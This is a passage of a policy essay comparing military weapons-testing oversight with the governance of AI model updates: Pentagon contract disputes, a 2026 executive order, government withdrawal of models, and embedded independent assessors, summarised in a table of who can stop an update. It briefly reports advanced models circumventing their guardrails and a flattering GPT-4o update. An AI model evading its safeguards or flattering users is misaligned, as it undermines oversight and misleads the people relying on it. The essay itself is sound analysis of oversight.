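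A related dispute concerns how the military may use a model. The January strategy called for contracts that permit "any lawful use", but in February 2026 Anthropic insisted during contract negotiations that the department not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred it from federal contracts, and that the dispute went to court.

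The military and the supplier both have reasonable concerns. A military can't depend on a weapon that a company may disable during a war because it dislikes the mission. But the supplier may know better than the buyer that its model is unreliable for choosing targets. If the supplier can neither restrict that use nor withdraw the model, its warning is only useful if an official with the authority to act listens, which makes an independent government tester more important.

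### Civilian developers and the government

A company that releases a public model usually decides for itself whether the test results are good enough. OpenAI did so in 2025 when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and again in 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The second decision shows that a company can choose to withhold its own model, but nobody outside OpenAI could have overruled either decision because of the test results.

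The US government has moved toward having a role before AI models are released. Under the executive order of June 2, 2026, the National Security Agency determines which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can voluntarily submit those models for review. Klare attributes the shift partly to evidence that advanced models had circumvented their guardrails, and partly to how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos finds flaws in software.

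Early access could also ease the military's timing problem. If the department's testers shared this access, which starts up to 30 days before release, they would have up to 60 days before the strategy's deadline. In the earlier example, the 45-day test would then finish before anyone in the military used the model.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1, after 19 days. Lawfare's analysis of the order calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because although developers may be free to decline a review, they now know that the government can take a model off the market.

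The withdrawal showed that an American agency can stop a released model quickly, but it also showed the drawbacks of doing so without a published standard. An AI developer can't prepare for a test that the government hasn't described, whereas a weapons program manager can read the criteria for the next milestone. Withdrawing a whole model because of a faulty update is also unnecessary if restoring the previous version would be enough.

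### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two developers brought in outsiders whose position resembles DOT&E's more closely. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

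OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could help with several problems that outside testers face. An embedded assessor may be able to see which version a safety test covered, read internal records and ask the engineers what changed. If the assessor also has the right to publish, a company that ignores a serious warning may later have to explain why.

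The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behavior, whereas METR's staff have no such authority and are inside the company because it agreed to have them. DOT&E also lacks power over the final decision, but a statute guarantees that it exists and reports to Congress. It lost most of its staff despite that guarantee.

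Redactions and delays can be legitimate, since a report might otherwise reveal trade secrets or explain how to misuse a model. But if an assessor's report appears two months after a monthly update, users will already have moved on to a newer version. It would be much more useful, and reveal few secrets, to publish a short statement at release saying whether the assessor had seen the final version and whether they had unresolved objections.

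### Who can actually stop an update

The next table compares the arrangements. The president and Congress can intervene in any of the military ones, but would rarely do so over a single update.

| Arrangement | Who checks the system from outside the program or company | Who can stop an update |
|---|---|---|
| Major weapons program | DOT&E and the service's testers | The program manager, or the milestone decision authority if the change needs its approval |
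| Missile defense, 2002 to 2020 | DOT&E, with reduced oversight | The agency's director |
| Missile defense since 2020 | DOT&E and independent cost estimators | The director, or the under secretary if a major program needs approval to advance |
| Rapid program not on DOT&E's list | The service's testers, if it uses them | The service running the program |
| Commercial model in military use | Government testers, if agencies provide for them | The supplier before delivery; the government by refusing approval |
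| Public model in the United States | Evaluators the company admits, and the government if the company submits the model | The developer; the Commerce Department has also forced whole models off the market |
| Public model in the European Union | The Commission's AI Office | The developer; the Commission can restrict the model's access to the market |

For public models in the United States, the outsiders best placed to notice a bad update have no power to stop it. Suppose an embedded assessor finds that an update lets through many more dangerous answers. The assessor can warn the company and later publish a report, but the company can still release the update if it thinks the risk is acceptable.

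The Commerce Department might be able to force the model off the market, but it may not hear about the problem in time, because small updates are unlikely to go through the voluntary review and many are never announced. Companies could partly fix this by letting assessors take an urgent, unresolved objection directly to a government agency with the power to act.
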